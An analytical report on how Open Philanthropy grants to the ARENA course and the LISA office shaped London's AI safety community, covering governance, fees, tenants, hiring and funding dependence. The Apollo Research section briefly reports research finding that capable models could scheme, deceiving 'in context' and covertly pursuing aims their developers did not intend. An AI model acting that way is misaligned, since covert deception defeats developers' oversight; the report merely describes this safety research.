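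The trustees, who have legal responsibility for the charity, are a separate group. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six. Two lead other organisations in the field: Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research group that runs a similar office. Kidd's position is more awkward because MATS's London extension is a tenant, so a decision about fees or space could affect both organisations. The chair, Charles Ciumei, is a senior barrister. Neither Brozowski nor Fox is on the board. This separation is clearer than in LISA's first year, when its founders were directors of the company and two of them also ran MATS.

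Fox also helped run ARENA while he was research director of LISA. ARENA's call for applicants to its fifth cohort and LISA's advert for a chief executive both appeared under his name on the LessWrong forum. This overlap is not surprising in such a small field, and it probably made the two projects easier to coordinate, but it also means that ARENA's praise for the office is not fully independent.

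Some of ARENA's grant money may have reached LISA as fees. LISA charged long-term residents, and its membership rules list ARENA as a programme that an organisation could run from the office, but neither project has said what ARENA paid. O'Rourke and McDougall had expected the move to LISA to save money, which is consistent with a low fee or none.

The amount was probably modest. LISA's basic budget is about $10,000 a year per researcher. At that rate, five weeks of desks for the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0 would have cost about £25,000, or a tenth of ARENA's July 2024 grant. At the core budget's rate, they would have cost about £47,000, just under a fifth of the grant.

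If ARENA paid LISA fees on this scale, LISA received somewhat more of Open Philanthropy's money than it was granted directly, though Open Philanthropy's total spending was the same. If ARENA paid nothing, LISA subsidised the course, and the earlier estimate of £7,450 per place in ARENA 4.0 is roughly £800 to £1,400 too low.

Other tenants relied on donors too. Apollo Research, for example, received several grants from Tallinn in 2023. So even if LISA's accounts showed a large income from fees, some of that money would have come from philanthropists.

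## How far the grants made London a centre for AI safety

London had the beginnings of an AI safety community before LISA opened in September 2023. Google DeepMind had its headquarters there and employed safety researchers. Conjecture hosted training programmes alongside its own work, and MATS had begun sending participants from Berkeley to London for an extension phase.

Open Philanthropy had already funded some AI safety work in London through two grants to Conjecture. *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records $457,380 in October 2022 for office space and operations during a London extension of MATS. *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records $245,000 in April 2023 for the third cohort's extension. The two grants total $702,380, nearly as much as ARENA and LISA received in 2023.

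The money helped to create something quite like LISA in the Moorgate office, months before LISA opened. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, McDougall wrote that ARENA 2.0 had benefited greatly from sharing offices with MATS participants and other safety organisations. Several people went on from ARENA to Apollo Research, Conjecture, the start-up Leap Labs and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

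The grants to LISA expanded an arrangement that was already working. Without LISA, the organisers could have rented another office if someone had paid for it, and Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder. London would have lost much more if Open Philanthropy had funded nothing in the city than if it had only turned down LISA.

### LISA's case for the city

Fox and colleagues argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices, listing Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also thought many researchers and software engineers in London wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

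The British government was another attraction. It had hosted the first AI safety summit, founded UK AISI and made immigration easier for researchers. Officials and researchers in London were within 30 minutes of each other, and the city was a convenient base for visitors from the United States and Europe. Yet few people had invested in shared facilities for the field.

London's laboratories, engineers and visa rules were good reasons to put an office there, but they make the office's own effect harder to establish. They did not depend on Open Philanthropy and would have drawn some safety work to London anyway. Open Philanthropy can take credit only for funding what was missing, which by LISA's account was somewhere to train and work.

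Many people wanted training. McDougall wrote that nearly 400 people had applied for ARENA's third cohort, which took 11. None of the next four cohorts attracted more applications, so the larger grants of 2024 and 2025 paid for places rather than creating demand.

### From course to job

LISA and ARENA could make London a centre for AI safety because ARENA's course brings people to the city, LISA's office puts them next to employers and research programmes, and some of them stay.

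ARENA drew its eighth cohort from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. But its reports do not give figures for how many participants already lived in Britain or how many stayed there afterwards.

There is better evidence that the office introduces people to each other. In autumn 2024 it held about 80 to 100 people, according to ARENA, and one participant reported meeting people from Apollo and BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses, "whom I could have never engaged with" otherwise. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn gave a careers talk to every cohort from 5.0 to 8.0, and UK AISI staff did so for three of the four. When ARENA asked the 26 participants in 8.0 for the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 mentioned personal connections.

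There is less evidence that these introductions lead to jobs in London. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that her first full-time research hire was a former ARENA participant whom she had met "in the office". This is the clearest named case, but they may not have met at LISA. ARENA had yet to run a course there when McDougall wrote his testimonial for the same page. If Rumbelow wrote hers at about that time, the two met either in the earlier shared office or at LISA after the course had ended.

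Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that one participant in the London extension of its fourth cohort had taken a job with a LISA tenant, and that several others had started projects with people they met there. He also wrote that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA", which is probably too strong, because MATS had already run extensions in London without it. The testimonials were hardly neutral, since four of the five people who wrote them, including Sleight and Rumbelow, sat on LISA's advisory board.

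ARENA's later reports are a little more useful. ARENA credits at least five hiring processes to its sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts, which had 82 participants in total, and links three of these processes to being at LISA as well as to the course. It attributes one directly to "doing ARENA at LISA", but does not name the employer. The hiring processes were counted on the last day of each programme, so the figures should be a minimum.

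When it advertised its seventh cohort, ARENA wrote that former participants had joined the research programmes MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, and had become engineers at Apollo, UK AISI and METR. METR, which evaluates AI models, is in California, so a job there is a success for ARENA and the field but does not help make London a centre. Fox and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and several universities had hired LISA residents, but did not say how many or where.

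### Apollo Research

Apollo has the best-known results of LISA's tenants. It studies scheming, which it defines as AI systems covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Apollo announced its launch in May 2023, four months before LISA opened, so LISA cannot be credited with its founding.

In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. It also published what it describes as the first evidence that the most capable models of the time could scheme "in context", meaning that they worked out how to deceive from their instructions and situation, without special training. In 2025 Apollo ran evaluations for all the major laboratories and worked with OpenAI on ways to reduce scheming.

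Hobbhahn wrote that LISA had given Apollo useful talks, conversations over meals and several research collaborations, and had saved its staff time by handling food and office equipment. These are real benefits for a young organisation, but he did not connect any particular result to them. Apollo would probably have done its main work from another office, because it needed good researchers, money and access to models far more than it needed LISA.

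Apollo has also become less dependent on charity. It was still inviting donations in December 2024, when it published its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (Apollo Research, 2024). On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y funded a product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Donors still pay for some of Apollo's research and governance work.

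Most of Apollo Research's staff still appear to be in London. Its job advert *Expression of Interest Operations*, from around spring 2026, describes a team of about 35 there. An earlier advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, places the London office in the same building as LISA.

Apollo Research, however, is expanding mostly in America. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a San Francisco office with three staff and a target of more than ten by the end of the year, and plans for a Washington office in June. By September, the company was offering every open role in both London and San Francisco. It can now compete for staff in California, but people no longer need to be in London to work for it.

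### The other tenants

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is probably the most productive research programme in the office. Participants spend 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and each team writes a paper with an experienced supervisor. LASR Labs reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one of which the organisers chose for an oral presentation. It also won a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, which, like NeurIPS, is a leading machine learning conference.

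It draws its supervisors largely from other London employers, including UK AISI, Apollo and Google DeepMind. One supervisor, McDougall, now works at DeepMind.

Will Saunter of BlueDot wrote that contacts in LISA's office had helped BlueDot find extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government. He also described working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and liked being able to talk directly to safety researchers. Of everything LISA's tenants have described, this best fits its argument about being close to government.

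The table shows which organisations appear in four descriptions of the office: LISA's founding announcement, ARENA's call for its seventh cohort, and LASR's two calls for applicants in 2026.

| Organisation | What it does | Founding announcement | Autumn 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Studies scheming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARENA | Engineering course | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
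| LASR Labs | Research programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | AI safety courses | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Pivotal | Research fellowship | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PIBBSS | Research fellowship | Yes | Yes | | |
| MATS extension | Mentored research | Yes | | | |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability start-up | Yes | | | |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps people start safety organisations | | Yes | | |
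| IAPS | AI policy research | | | | Yes |
| Tarbell | Supports journalism about AI | | | | Yes |

The descriptions name only some of the tenants, so an omission is weak evidence that a tenant had left. MATS participants, for instance, were in the office in autumn 2025, according to a participant in ARENA 6.0. BlueDot is the most likely to have left, since LASR Labs named it in March but not in September. The arrival of IAPS and Tarbell suggests that the office now serves policy and journalism as well as technical research.

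### Other causes of London's growth

UK AISI is probably a bigger reason than LISA for safety researchers to be in London. It offers them government jobs, and its staff teach and supervise in the programmes at LISA. It also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research worldwide. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards in its first round. The project has £27 million, more than six times the combined value of the ARENA and LISA grants.

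The project makes London an important source of alignment funding, but much of that money will go to researchers elsewhere. The three awards that UK AISI chose to describe went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to teams led from American universities.

Fox and colleagues argued that UK AISI did not make LISA redundant, because the institute concentrated on evaluating frontier models while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They added that Apollo was already one of the institute's partners. LISA and the institute do seem to help each other, but Apollo also became known for evaluation, so the division of labour is less clear than Fox and colleagues suggested.

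The laboratories matter at least as much. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a two-day meeting that FAR.AI held in March, gives a rough idea of who does London's senior research. More than 200 people attended. Of the 34 speakers, eight were from Google DeepMind, four had posts at UK AISI, and Apollo and MATS had one each. Speakers at such events tend to be senior, so the count understates the importance of programmes for newcomers. Even so, most of London's established researchers seem to work for employers that the ARENA and LISA grants did not fund.

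Open Philanthropy also made other grants in London. In October 2024 it recommended £1,256,600 (about $1.64 million) to Arcadia Impact, the organisation behind LASR. The grant also covered the Safe AI London initiative, an office called LEAH, and local groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Together, this grant, the two MATS grants and the money for ARENA and LISA come to about $7.6 million. Any grants to Apollo would raise the total.

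The Arcadia grant therefore contributed more to LASR's papers than LISA's grant did. Arcadia had its own office, so LASR could probably have run in London without LISA, though its participants would have met fewer people from other organisations.

The evidence for a specific result is strongest for the ARENA grants. They allowed the course to grow from 11 people in early 2024 to nearly 30 at a time, and ARENA thanked no other funder in its reports on the 4.0, 6.0 and 8.0 courses. Without the grants, fewer safety engineers would almost certainly have trained in London.

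The grants to LISA probably made its office larger and more secure. The office might have opened without them, because Tallinn seems to have provided more than half of the known start-up money. Neither set of grants explains why DeepMind, UK AISI or Apollo are in London, and those employers are a large part of what makes the city a centre for AI safety.

### More trainees than jobs

LISA's founders gave the shortage of AI safety jobs as a reason for opening the office. ARENA trained 84 people between April 2025 and February 2026, more than twice as many as Apollo employs in London. LISA's tenants could not have hired most of these trainees, even if they had recruited nobody else.

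Many people go on from one programme to another. Someone might take ARENA's course, join LASR and then apply to MATS, perhaps spending most of that time in the same building. This is a sensible way to become a researcher, but each programme can count the same person as a success, so adding up their alumni would exaggerate how many people London has brought into the field.

LASR's results are the best evidence against this worry. LASR reports that 90 percent of its former participants went on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including UK AISI, Apollo, OpenAI and the part of the European Commission that handles the AI Act. A high figure is not surprising, because LASR selects people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year, and it does not say how many found work in Britain. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a shortage of jobs is not stopping most people who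 complete its programme from working in the field. The shortage is likely to be a bigger problem for those who finish ARENA but do not get a place on a longer programme.

New organisations could also create jobs. ARENA writes that some of its alumni have started their own, but it does not name these organisations or say how many people they employ.

The programmes also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported ARENA's course, the office where ARENA teaches it, and LASR, which some ARENA participants join next. A change in the funder's priorities could hurt all three at once. LASR also lists Coefficient Giving among the places where its alumni now work. This dependence may discourage people in London from criticising the funder's choices, since many of them will want its money or a job there.

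The main employers depend less on Coefficient Giving. Apollo has investors and paying customers, and UK AISI is part of the government. The Alignment Project's partners include OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, London would probably keep most of its senior researchers, but training new ones would be much harder.
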